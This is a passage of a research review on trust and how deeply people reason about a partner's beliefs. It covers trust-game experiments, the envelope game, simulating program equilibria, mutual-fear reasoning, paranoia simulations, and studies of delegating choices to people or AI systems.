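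Perret and colleagues point out that measuring trust by how rarely people check lets an observer identify it without knowing what anyone is thinking, and distinguish it from cooperation. But the measure also picks up people who have stopped checking for other reasons. A shopkeeper too tired to count the till would look as trusting as one who has full confidence in the assistant.

### Do people check less as they go on?

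*Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014) reports an experiment on checking in which 152 students in Heidelberg played a trust game in pairs for twelve rounds. If the truster didn't trust, both players got 15 tokens. If the truster did, the trustee could either share, which gave the truster 30 and the trustee 25, or keep, which gave the truster 5 and the trustee 50. In one version, trusters learned automatically what the trustee had done. In another they had to ask, and in a third they had to ask and pay 5 tokens for the answer. Trustees never found out whether anyone had checked on them, so a check could not offend them the way the minimum offended Falk and Kosfeld's agents.

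The price did not significantly affect how often people trusted. They trusted 64% of the time when the information was automatic, 69% when they had to ask for it, and 71% when they had to pay. But the price greatly affected how often they checked. When asking was free, they checked after all 233 times they trusted. When it cost 5 tokens, they checked 47% of the time, mostly in the early rounds.

This looks much like the trusting strategy, with frequent checks at first and occasional ones later. But a player who calculated and felt no trust would also check early and then stop, because information is worth less as the end of the game approaches. A truster who catches a cheat in round 2 can avoid a loss of 10 tokens in each of the ten remaining rounds. One who catches a cheat in round 11 can avoid only one such loss, and catching one in round 12 prevents none. A game with no known last round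 would remove this explanation, although a calculating player might still check less as favorable evidence accumulated.

When checking was free, every truster checked. If trust were an attitude of not questioning, as Nguyen suggests, at least a few might have been content not to look. The trusters may have been curious or wanted to know how much they had earned. Still, the experiment suggests that people stop checking on strangers because checking costs something, and that trust lets them tolerate not knowing.

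### Not looking at the cost

The trustee, as well as the truster, can stop calculating, and this may be what makes the trustee worth trusting. Someone who agrees at once to proofread a colleague's paper makes a better impression than someone who first asks how many pages it has, even if both end up reading it. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) use the envelope game to explain this in *Cooperate without looking*.

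In each round, B receives a sealed envelope containing the amount B could gain by defecting. B chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. A sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. If A continues, another round follows with a fixed probability.

Suppose each cooperative round is worth 1 to each player and the chance of another round is 0.9, so a lasting relationship runs for ten rounds on average and is worth 10. The envelope contains 2 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2. A loses 5 whenever B defects.

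If B opens the envelope and finds 20, defecting is worth more than the whole future of the relationship, so B will defect, and A knows it. A partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low brings A 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.2 a round, so A is better off leaving. If B never looks, the temptation is worth only its average, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6. That is less than the relationship's future value of 10, so B prefers to keep cooperating and A can rely on B.

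To keep it shut, A ends the relationship if B looks, even if B then cooperates. A B who is going to lose the relationship anyway might as well defect after looking, and this brings 5.6 on average, still less than 10. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. In general, not looking makes the difference when

average temptation ≤ *v* / (1 − *w*) < largest temptation

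where *v* is what B gains from each cooperative round and *w* is the chance of another one. If the largest temptation in the example were 8 instead of 20, B would cooperate whatever the envelope contained, and A would have no reason to care whether B looked. A would also have little reason to care if defections did A hardly any harm.

B gives up the occasional 20 in exchange for A's trust, which is how the model can explain a habit that seems wasteful. A strategic B would like to look, take the 20 when it comes and cooperate the rest of the time. B would earn about 17 instead of 10 if A put up with this, but A doesn't because A would lose.

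Hoffman and colleagues also let populations of As and Bs learn by trial and error, starting from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies for each of 50 values of *v*. Many populations settled on cooperation without looking in the range where the theory allows it. In others, Bs always defected and As left, which is an equilibrium for any payoffs. Players can therefore learn not to look without understanding why it works, and may just feel that looking would be wrong. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) makes a similar argument for players who interact only once. Not looking makes them more attractive as partners because it suggests that a high temptation won't sway them.

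The argument depends on A being able to tell whether B has looked. If B could peek in secret, B would do so and defect whenever the envelope contained 20, so A could infer nothing from seeing the envelope shut. Hoffman and colleagues think looking is often hard to hide, because people who weigh what they would lose by cooperating take longer, ask questions and sometimes blush or stammer. This seems right for face-to-face requests, but it is less convincing for a colleague who gets the request by email, counts the pages and answers warmly an hour later.

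They also apply the model to love, taboos and the dislike of politicians who follow the polls. Suggesting a prenuptial agreement, for instance, may hurt because it shows that one partner has been thinking about the costs of leaving. These applications are mostly conjecture. The researchers say they haven't shown that people are unable to display love while thinking about what they give up for it.

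### Does a watched person calculate less?

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested part of this theory. In one, people could choose whether to find out what it would cost them to cooperate. In the other, they always saw the cost, and the researchers measured how long they spent considering it. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating cooperators more than people who calculated before cooperating, and the uncalculating cooperators did behave in a more trustworthy way.

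The effort of calculating can't by itself explain why people calculate less when someone is watching, so reputation must be part of the reason. Not looking may reflect trustworthiness rather than cause it, since kind people may care less about what they would have to give up and so have less reason to look. Either way, A can use not looking as a sign of trustworthiness.

It is more surprising that leaving the envelope shut remains a reliable sign when people do it for an audience. One reason may be that bad partners give up more by not looking. B loses nothing by leaving the envelope shut if B means to cooperate anyway, but gives up the chance to defect for 20 if B would take it. B can keep that chance only by looking when the stakes might be large and not when they are small, which could deceive A.

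The envelope game only partly supports the claim that trust ends higher-order reasoning. If A is convinced that B isn't weighing the downsides of cooperating, A doesn't have to work out what B stands to gain today, or whether B thinks A would notice. But to become convinced, A has to pay attention to how B thinks, which a truster in Han and colleagues' model never does. And once A knows that people calculate less when watched, A may wonder whether B is behaving naturally or knows that A is watching, which again requires A to reason about B's beliefs. A can avoid this only if B can't fake the sign of not calculating, or if faking it wouldn't be worthwhile for B.

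### Programs that simulate each other

Computer programs can face the regress literally. In a program game, each player submits a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. An obvious strategy is to run the other program and copy its move. If both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever produces an answer.

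In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids endless mutual simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes it as cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise running its opponent and copying the result. Suppose two such programs meet, each with a 10% chance of cooperating outright. If the first doesn't, it runs the second, which has the same chance, and so on. The chain takes ten program runs on average, and the chance that it is still going after 50 is about half of one percent. The last program run cooperates, and each program above it copies the result, so both players always cooperate, however long the chain is.

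With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 1. A player who submitted a program that always defects would average 0.2, getting 2 in the one case out of ten when the other program cooperates outright and 0 otherwise. The other player would lose 0.1 on average. A smaller probability of cooperating outright would reduce that loss but lengthen the chain, to about 100 runs for two copies if the probability is one in a hundred. A truster deciding how often to check faces a similar tradeoff, with the burden of checking in place of computing time.

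*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) links these chains to repeated games, in a variant where programs can use more elaborate strategies than copying. Each simulation is like an earlier round, and the program that stops simulating acts as if it were in the first round, with no past to respond to. Copying the simulated opponent is then much like tit-for-tat, except that a player can respond to simulated past rounds with a partner it has never met.

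With three players, the method starts too many simulations. Each program has to simulate two others, so with a one-in-ten chance of stopping, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average. After ten levels, about 357 would be running at once, and the number would keep growing. A higher chance of stopping would prevent this growth, but the program would then have to cooperate without simulating anyone at least half the time, which would make it easy for defectors to exploit.

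Other programs avoid simulation altogether. The simplest cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This makes it fragile, because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to the code of one copy is enough to make the other defect. A more robust kind searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two programs of this kind cooperate with each other because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, the theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and the programs cooperate if they can search far enough to find it. Oesterheld shows that a program of this kind also cooperates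 with one that simulates.

Oesterheld's program is trusting only in a loose sense. It does take a risk without any guarantee when it cooperates without simulating its partner, and this ends the chain of nested simulations. But it has the same one-in-ten chance of doing so with every partner, including one whose code plainly says that it always defects, so nothing it learns about its partner affects when it stops. The rest of the time, it runs the partner's whole decision process, which is a closer examination than any suspicious person could make.

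The default action matters more than the fact that the program stops. A program that defected one time in ten, and otherwise copied its opponent, would end the regress just as quickly. But two such programs would always defect against each other, and each player would get nothing.

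## How deeply people model a partner, and what happens when they do not stop

Anyone who can read a program's code can see how it decides when to stop simulating its partner, but researchers have to infer from a person's behavior how deeply that person reasons about a partner.

### Estimating depth from ten rounds of play

Ray and colleagues built their model of the ten-round trust game partly to classify real players. The model predicts how each type of player would behave. A type consists of a level of reasoning (0, 1 or 2), some initial beliefs about the partner and, for trustees, a weak or strong dislike of earning more than the partner. Level-0 players in this model form a simple picture of their partner, unlike those in the cognitive hierarchy model. The researchers classify each real player as the type that makes the player's actual choices most probable.

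Suppose a level-1 investor would make each of the observed choices with probability 0.4, and a level-2 investor with probability 0.3. The evidence favours level 1 by only 4 to 3 after one round, but by (0.4 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1, after ten. A researcher who began by thinking the two levels equally likely would then be about 95% sure of level 1.

Ray and colleagues classified 48 pairs of students who never learned who their partner was and 54 pairs who met. Many anonymous pairs had an investor above level 0 and a cooperative trustee. The model classed 48% of the anonymous trustees as cooperative, but only 30% of those who had met their investor. Investors got back $1.20 per dollar in the anonymous pairs and $1.09 in the pairs who had met, so meeting the partner did not make these trustees more generous.

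Investors at different levels also respond differently to low returns. A level-0 investor gives up on a trustee who returns little at the start, while a level-2 investor keeps offering money even to one who returns less than a fair share. In this game, deeper reasoning makes investors steadier rather than simply more suspicious.

Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, used a model of this kind to classify players from 195 pairs in a multi-round exchange game as having low, medium or high depth of thought. A three-step scale cannot show where people stop, because someone who reasons five levels deep can score no higher than "high". A model whose highest level is 2 has the same limitation.

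### Kindness and foresight can look like depth

A trustee who returns $30 out of $45 in the first round may be kind, or may be hoping for a larger investment in the second. To test how well their method separates such cases, Ray and colleagues generated 450 games between simulated players whose types they knew, then used the method to classify the players. It correctly identified most investors and could tell cooperative trustees from uncooperative ones, but it tended to overestimate how deeply trustees reasoned. It was very likely to class a level-1 trustee who felt little guilt as level 2, because such trustees return a lot early on to coax the investor into investing more.

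Foresight causes a similar problem. A trustee who thinks only about the current round has no selfish reason to return any of the $45. One who looks four rounds ahead can see that returning $30 may bring several more large investments. Both may have the same view of what the investor believes about them, so a researcher who ignores foresight might mistake a difference in planning for a difference in how deeply they model the investor.

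Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, estimate how many rounds ahead people plan as well as how they reason about a partner's beliefs. A later version of the method, in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, stores the results for lower levels of reasoning and reuses them for higher ones, so computation grows in proportion to the depth of reasoning instead of exponentially. This version is practical only if players look at most four steps ahead. How far ahead people plan seems to vary between groups. According to *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, adults who had taken part in an early-childhood programme planned further ahead when playing the investor.

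Research outside trust games gives similarly low estimates of reasoning depth. *Quantifying Recursive Mentalizing Depth for Social Navigation* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked people in virtual reality to walk through one of two doors while avoiding a virtual person. Based on their choices, confidence and walking paths, it estimated that people reasoned one level deep with 80% probability and two levels deep with 20% probability. However, the task required people to avoid a collision, not to trust the virtual person with anything.

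### Asking people what they expect

Researchers can learn more by asking players about their beliefs. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied 394 students who played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a randomly chosen partner. Before each game, the students picked one of ten strategies, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting. In the first and last games, they also guessed how often other players had picked each strategy, and they earned more money for more accurate guesses.

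The guesses matter because two people can choose the same strategy for different reasons, and only their beliefs reveal the difference. A level-1 player, who thinks that others pick strategies at random, may decide always to defect. A level-2 player may do the same because they expect everyone else always to defect.

Gill and Rosokha checked whether each student's choices and beliefs both fitted level 1, level 2, both or neither.

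| Level that fits | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Either level | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

These figures allow for errors of about 11% or 12%. Gill and Rosokha chose that allowance because it assigns a single level to as many students as possible, but most students still don't get one. Gill and Rosokha excluded higher levels because they thought such reasoning implausible with ten strategies to consider.

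The students moved towards level 2 with experience, and those who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2 than level 1. They changed partners after every game and had no chance to come to trust anyone in particular, so their move towards level 2 does not contradict the idea that people who get used to each other need to think less.

None of these studies shows people reasoning less deeply as they come to trust a partner. To test whether they do, researchers would have to estimate depth of reasoning separately for the early and late rounds of the same relationship. Ten rounds are barely enough for one reliable estimate, so researchers would need either a much longer relationship or repeated reports from the players of what they believed.

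### What brain scans can add

Brain scans might show a change that can't be seen in people's choices. If a region that is active when people think about other minds becomes less active as A gets to know B, perhaps A has stopped modelling B.

*Neural correlates of economic game playing* describes an experiment in which two partners saw each other by webcam and then played 36 voluntary trust games and 16 control games. In each trust game, one of them had six seconds to decide whether to trust the other. Because the same two people played so many games, researchers can compare early decisions with late ones.

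Xiang and colleagues found distinct neural responses in players they had classed at different depths of reasoning. Ray and colleagues predicted that brain regions associated with thinking about other minds would be more active in investors who give more. If they are right, the investors who behave most trustingly model their partners more than other investors do.

It is hard to infer from brain activity whether someone is modelling a partner. *How Do Acquired Political Identities Influence Our Neural Processing toward Others* reports on people who played a trust game knowing that all their partners were simulated. Three regions that earlier research links to thinking about other people's intentions (the temporoparietal junction, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex) were nevertheless more active when the simulated partner was presented as human than when it was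 presented as a computer. The players may have been treating the human-like programs as real people, or these regions may respond to signs of humanity even when the player is not working out what the partner believes.

It is even riskier to infer from *lower* activity that modelling has stopped. After thirty games, a player may be bored or paying less attention. A scan also compares one condition with another, so a region can be less active than before and still be in use. A player who worked out in the third game what the partner expects can also remember it in the thirtieth, and so stop reasoning about the partner's beliefs while still holding a second-order belief and acting on it.

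Similar caution applies to interpreting a brain region's response to a partner's behaviour. Suppose one partner has shared in one of two games, so A puts the chance of sharing at 0.5. A betrayal lowers that estimate to about 0.33. If another partner has shared in 18 of 20 games, a betrayal lowers A's estimate only from 0.90 to about 0.86. A region that tracks changes in A's estimate would respond less to the second partner's betrayal, even though A updates the estimate after every game. A researcher would need a long run of bad behaviour to identify a truster who has stopped learning. If the second partner shared in only 10 of the next 20 games, A's estimate would fall to 0.70 if A were still learning, but stay at 0.90 if A had stopped.

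### When another level is worth the effort

People may also stop modelling a partner because it isn't worth the effort. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) separate deciding how deeply to model someone from the modelling itself. A person can choose the wrong depth and still reason correctly at that depth. Wagner and colleagues argue that people working towards a shared goal need only very shallow modelling and can rely on social norms, while competition makes deeper modelling useful.

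*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) proposes a rule under which an agent stops reasoning when the likely gain in its payoff from another round isn't worth the effort, or when it has no capacity left.

To apply the rule to the game of A and B, suppose A puts the chance that B will share at 0.6, which makes trusting worth 6. A expects that thinking about B's beliefs would change this estimate to either 0.3 or 0.9, with equal probability. A would take the safe 5 if the estimate fell to 0.3, and would trust B and get 9 on average if it rose to 0.9. Thinking about B's beliefs therefore brings A 7 on average, compared with 6 for trusting right away, so it is worthwhile if the effort reduces A's payoff by less than 1.

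Suppose the estimate is 0.9, and one more level of reasoning could only change it to 0.8 or 1. A would trust B in either case, so the extra level would not change the decision and A should stop, even if thinking takes hardly any effort. For the same reason, if the estimate is 0.1 and no amount of thought could raise it above one half, A should stop and take the 5.

Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, use confidence in place of payoff. An agent adds another level of reasoning only if it expects this to increase its confidence by at least a fixed amount. If A expects a confidence of 0.60 at the first level, 0.75 at the second and 0.79 at the third, and the smallest worthwhile increase is 0.05, A stops after the second. A also stops when it reaches the limit of its own ability or of the ability it attributes to B, since working out what B thinks A thinks is pointless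 if B never considers what A thinks.

Confidence can be misleading, though. In Gurney and Marsella's model, A tries out explanations of B's behaviour and scores how well each one fits, from 0 to 1. In one version, A's overall confidence is one minus the product of the misfits, where each misfit is one minus the fit. Suppose B has shared three times, and "B is kind" and "B is building up a reputation in order to cheat later" both have a fit of 0.7. A's confidence is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. If A stops reasoning once confidence reaches 0.9, A is left with two explanations that make opposite predictions about the last round. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that high confidence in their model means that A can make sense of B's behaviour, not that A has found the one correct explanation.

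Both proposals are theoretical and leave many of their formulas to be settled by later simulations and experiments. They also don't fully remove the regress, because A has to estimate the value of a level of reasoning before doing it, and that estimate takes thought too. Gurney and Marsella fix in advance the smallest increase in confidence that makes another level worthwhile, but A still has to estimate how much confidence that level would add.

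### Stopping because of effort and stopping because of trust

An A who has decided that more thought isn't worth the effort may look just like an A who trusts B, but they should react differently when circumstances change. Suppose A counts the effort of thinking about B's beliefs as a loss of 2. In the example above, A would gain only 1 from it, so A doesn't do it. If all the payoffs in the game were ten times as large and the effort stayed the same, the gain would be 10, and this A should start thinking again, while an A who trusts B might not.

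Raising the stakes is an imperfect test of whether people stopped reasoning about a partner out of trust or to save effort, if Levy is right that it makes trusters more alert too. Making the reasoning easier may be a better test. Suppose a mutual friend offers to tell A exactly what B thinks of A. If A stopped only to save effort, A has no reason to refuse, but a truster might say there's no need. Goeschl and Jarke's trusters all checked their partner's conduct when checking was free, but people may be less curious about a partner's beliefs.

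Trust could also shorten reasoning through the stopping rule. Parents who put the chance of a good evening at 0.98 have little reason to expect a few more minutes of thought to change their plans. Their confident first-order belief is enough to explain why they stop almost at once, without any special attitude of not questioning. They should start reasoning again if they learn something that could change their decision, such as that the babysitter left her last three jobs in a hurry.

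### Fear of the other's fear

If neither trust nor effort stops two people from reasoning about each other, the reasoning can do harm. The American economist Thomas Schelling described such a case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A homeowner hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both want the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the homeowner is about to shoot. The homeowner may shoot because he expects this, and the burglar may expect the homeowner to reason this way. Schelling was mainly concerned with nuclear war, and he asked whether such expectations could turn a small temptation to strike first into a reason to attack.

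The following payoffs are an illustration, and the numbers are not Schelling's.

| | The other holds fire | The other shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 10 | −10 |
| Shoot | 8 | 0 |

Both do best if nobody shoots. Let *q* be the chance that the other person shoots. Holding fire is worth 10 − 20*q* and shooting is worth 8 − 8*q*, so holding fire is better when *q* is below one sixth, or about 17%.

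Now suppose one person in ten is violent and always shoots. Another is so nervous that they shoot if they see even a 5% chance of being shot at. The other eight are ordinary people with the payoffs in the table, and everyone knows these proportions.

An ordinary person who thinks only about violent people puts *q* at 10% and holds fire. One who thinks a step further realises that nervous people will also shoot because they fear the violent ones. That raises *q* to 20%, and the ordinary person shoots. At the next step, each ordinary person expects the others to have worked this out and puts *q* at 100%. When everyone shoots, each person gets 0, whereas ordinary people would have averaged 6 each if they had all held fire.

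In this example, deeper reasoning needs some initial fear to build on, though that fear can be mistaken. If nobody were violent and everyone knew it, nervous people would have no reason to shoot, and the chain would never start. But if one person in five were nervous and wrongly believed that a minority was violent, everyone else would face a 20% chance of being shot at by someone who was merely afraid.

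A homeowner who simply trusted the burglar not to shoot would escape this reasoning, but trusting an armed stranger like that would be reckless. Changing the payoffs is safer. Suppose the homeowner is wearing body armour, so that his loss from being shot at while holding fire is only 2. Holding fire is then better as long as *q* is below one half. If everyone has armour, ordinary people who have counted both the violent and the nervous still put *q* at only 20%, so they hold fire. Thinking through further levels doesn't change their minds. Schelling argued along these lines that two nuclear powers are safer when each has weapons that could survive a first strike. Neither side then has to trust the other's intentions, because neither would gain much by shooting first or risk much by waiting.

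### When deeper reasoning protects and when it misleads

Schelling's homeowner and burglar may understand each other perfectly, but deep reasoning can also go wrong because the partner is simpler than A assumes. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who doesn't wave back in the street. The friend may not have seen you, may have seen you and chosen to ignore you, or may have followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you. Each successive explanation requires the friend to have given you more thought.

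Alon and colleagues simulated this problem with a bargaining game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split it as proposed, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The simulations include three kinds of sender:

- A random sender offers any amount, whatever the receiver does.
- A simple sender begins by offering nothing, then offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance.
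- A scheming sender thinks about what the receiver believes and tries to exploit it.

A plain receiver considers only whether the sender is random or simple. This works well against a simple sender, because the receiver can refuse low offers until better ones arrive. Refusing a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so in that case the receiver accepts anything above its minimum.

The scheming sender exploits this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a simple sender would be very unlikely to make. The plain receiver concludes that the offers are random and stops refusing, and from then on the sender offers as little as possible.

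A wary receiver reasons one level deeper than the scheming sender, so it sees through the sender's trick. It also refuses low offers to pretend that it won't settle for less than 0.35, which persuades some senders to offer more. It does better than a plain receiver would against the same sender, although the sender still has an advantage.

The same wariness is a handicap with more innocent partners. When the sender really is random, the wary receiver suspects a trick and needs five rounds on average to recognise that it is, while the plain receiver needs two.

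The wary receiver does worse with a simple sender, which it can't recognise because it assumes that any sender that isn't random must be scheming. A schemer would open with more than nothing, so when a simple sender opens with nothing, the receiver decides that it must be random and accepts most of its offers. The sender raises its offers only after a refusal, so they stay low and the receiver never learns that it was wrong. For example, a receiver who accepts 0.05 in all twelve rounds ends up with 0.6, while one who refuses six times and then gets 0.5 in each remaining round ends up with 3.

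Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar process may contribute to paranoia, in which people see malice in behaviour that has a simpler explanation. The simulations only partly fit this idea. The wary receiver does suspect the random sender of deceiving it, but in the main simulations it loses most when it mistakes a simple sender for a random one and so believes itself powerless rather than cheated.

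When the researchers also made all the players choose more erratically, the wary receiver interpreted a random sender's odd offers as mistakes by a well-meaning partner. Ambiguous behaviour made the receiver suspicious only if it thought the behaviour was deliberate.

The wary receiver's mistakes come from both its depth of reasoning and its assumption that a thinking partner must be exactly one level below it. Alon and colleagues suggest letting it consider partners at several lower levels. It could then refuse one offer, notice that the next was higher, and realise that it was dealing with a simple sender. Trusting the sender instead of trying to explain its offers would not have helped, because a trusting receiver would have accepted the low offers too.

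These results come from simulations, and the paper proposes an experiment to see whether people behave similarly. If the theory is right, people prone to paranoia will read too much into the behaviour of simple partners but do as well as anyone against deceptive ones. Wagner and colleagues also warn that deep modelling can make people see harm in a cooperative situation, but this warning is based on the same simulations and is not separate evidence. Other research has linked paranoia to beliefs about partners that are slow to change, which may have little to do with how many levels someone considers.

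### Could evolution favour optimistic reasoning?

People sometimes make mistakes when they reason about a partner, and the direction of those mistakes may matter. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studies this with the centipede game. Two players take turns to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass, and whoever ends the game takes four fifths of it.

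In the six-turn version, player 1 gets 0.4 by ending the game at once. If player 1 passes and player 2 then ends it, player 1 gets 0.2 and player 2 gets 0.8. If both always pass, player 1 gets 25.6 and player 2 gets 6.4. But player 2 could get 12.8 by ending the game on the last turn, and backward induction from there leads player 1 to end it at once. In the model, a player must reason five levels deep to reach this conclusion.

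Saponara and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who copy those who do well. Some players don't reason about their partner and aim for their own largest payoff. Others reason to some depth, with a chance of error at each level. Unbiased reasoners can err in either direction about how long the game will last. Positively biased reasoners err only towards expecting it to last longer, and negatively biased ones only towards expecting it to end sooner.

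Positively biased reasoners did best. The researchers chose error rates to fit the model to two earlier experiments with people. At an error rate of about 19% per level, positively biased players who reasoned one level deep took over the whole population once players were sensitive enough to differences in payoff. At 6%, positively biased reasoners made up more than 60% of the population, and two levels was the most common depth. Players who always ended the game as early as possible never took over.

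The payoffs on the first turn suggest why optimism helps. Player 1 gets 0.4 by ending the game, or 0.2 by passing if player 2 then ends it, so passing risks only 0.2. If player 2 also passes, player 1 can end the game on the next turn with 1.6. Passing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that player 2 will pass is above one in seven. In the game of A and B, A should trust B only if the chance that B will share is above one half, so a mistaken belief in B's goodwill is much more likely to leave A worse off.

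The length of the game also matters. With four turns, no direction of bias had a clear advantage. Positively biased reasoners made up more than half of the population at error rates between 11% and 20% with six turns, and between 5% and 20% with eight turns. When errors were too frequent, players who didn't reason about their partner did better than those who did. At some error rates both kinds of player could coexist, with about 60% reasoning optimistically one level deep and 40% not reasoning about their partner.

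Thinking took no effort in this model, but deep reasoners still disappeared. With a 19% chance of error at each level, a player reasons through one level without a mistake 81% of the time, two levels 66% of the time and five levels only 35% of the time. Each extra level makes the conclusion less reliable, so a player may do better to stop early even if thinking is effortless and the partner is a stranger.

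The model's bias is optimism about what the partner will do, so it is closer to an inflated first-order belief than to Nguyen's attitude of not questioning. Saponara and colleagues compare it to wishful thinking but note that a taste for risk might fit their results equally well. Their players also have fixed beliefs, so they never learn from a partner's conduct. Most importantly, the advantage of optimism depends on a pot that keeps doubling. Parents choosing a babysitter could lose far more than the pleasant evening they stand to gain, so they have no similar reason to be optimistic about a stranger.

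## Delegating a decision to a person or a machine

If A delegates a decision to a machine and believes it has no intentions, A doesn't need second-order beliefs about what the machine thinks, as a parent might have about a babysitter, so the regress never starts. People might therefore be more willing to delegate to machines than to each other. Recent experiments have found that people sometimes prefer a machine, but they provide little evidence that people stop thinking about how it will decide.

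### What people expect of a language model

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the beauty contest, in which the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. They played in groups of three for a £3 prize, first against other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. They learned no results until the end.

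The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Half of them chose lower numbers against the models, by about 18 points on average. Three students chose zero, the equilibrium, against people, and eleven chose it against the models. Six of the eleven said the models could work out that zero was the answer. A model that chose zero by reasoning would have to expect low numbers from everyone else, so these students were in effect crediting it with beliefs about the other players. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize. This is odd, since the prize is £3 in total whatever the players choose.

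In fact both models answered 50. The students lost no money by their mistake, because any number below 50 beats two players who choose 50. If a student chose zero, the average was 33.3 and the target was 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50, so the student won the whole £3 instead of the £1 share they had expected. People can therefore badly misjudge a machine and still have no reason to revise their opinion of it.

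The evidence for a difference is modest. Everyone played people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played the models. When the researchers left out the one session in which the relevant game against people came at the start, the gap between the averages shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer significant. The increase in zeros remained, but chance alone would produce one that large about one time in fifteen. The models' answers came from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in February 2024. Both models are now very old, and people's expectations may have changed since.

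Both of the students' expectations have some basis. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) compares fifteen studies of language models and people in strategic games, and finds that the models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In one of the studies, however, models did worse than people at a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places. In another, a simulated market, the models' behaviour varied less than people's. If that is common, A may have less to work out about a model than about a stranger, because A can learn more from watching it once about what it will do next time.

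Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported nine experiments in 2021 in which people played classic games with either a person or an AI system. They expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, but they took advantage of it more. Guilt aversion would explain this, because someone who thinks a machine expects nothing, or can't be disappointed, has no reason to feel guilty about letting it down. People may also not care how much a machine earns.

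### Who gets the hard choice

For years, most research suggested that people were reluctant to let machines make decisions for them. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms humans. In 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions, even when the decisions turned out well, because they thought machines could not fully think or feel.

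Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, point out that many such studies asked about hypothetical cases or put people in the position of an observer. They gave their own participants a real decision. In the first of two experiments, 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, chose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, half the participants could pass the decision to another participant, and the other half could pass it to an AI system.

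Few people delegated, but more did so to an AI (17%) than to a person (6.75%). The second experiment, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, produced the same pattern (27.8% against 18.3%).

In the first experiment, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision. Only one of the 27 who delegated to a person gave that reason. Thirteen of those who chose the AI and 12 of those who chose a person said they wanted to hand over responsibility. If these answers are taken at face value, more people chose the AI mainly because they thought it would decide better.

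The participants had no information that the AI was competent, though. Hüholt and Szech had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it roughly imitated another participant, and they told people nothing about how it worked. They suspect that people convinced themselves the AI was good because they wanted to avoid making the decision. To test this, they told some participants in the second experiment that the decision was only hypothetical. When the delegate was the AI, participants rated AI's ability to make such choices at 2.81 out of 5 if their decision was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When the delegate was a person, the rating was 2.47 in both cases.

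The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the real decision probably caused the higher rating. But the difference is small, and even the higher rating is below the middle of the scale. A real decision may simply have made people think harder about the AI. Those who could delegate only to a person had no reason to think about AI until the questionnaire, so their stable ratings don't rule this out. If Hüholt and Szech are right, these people fail Hieronymi's test, because relief from a hard choice is a reason to hand it over but does not bear on whether the AI will choose well.

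Other studies differ on whether potential losses make a machine more attractive. Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, found across three studies that people preferred delegating to AI over delegating to a person, especially when the decision involved losses. They based their prediction partly on research into social risk, the risk that comes from depending on another person's choice. People were more willing to delegate to a person, but not to an AI, when they were given an explanation of how the delegate reached decisions. Perhaps they had more questions about the person to begin with, or the AI's explanation did not reassure them.

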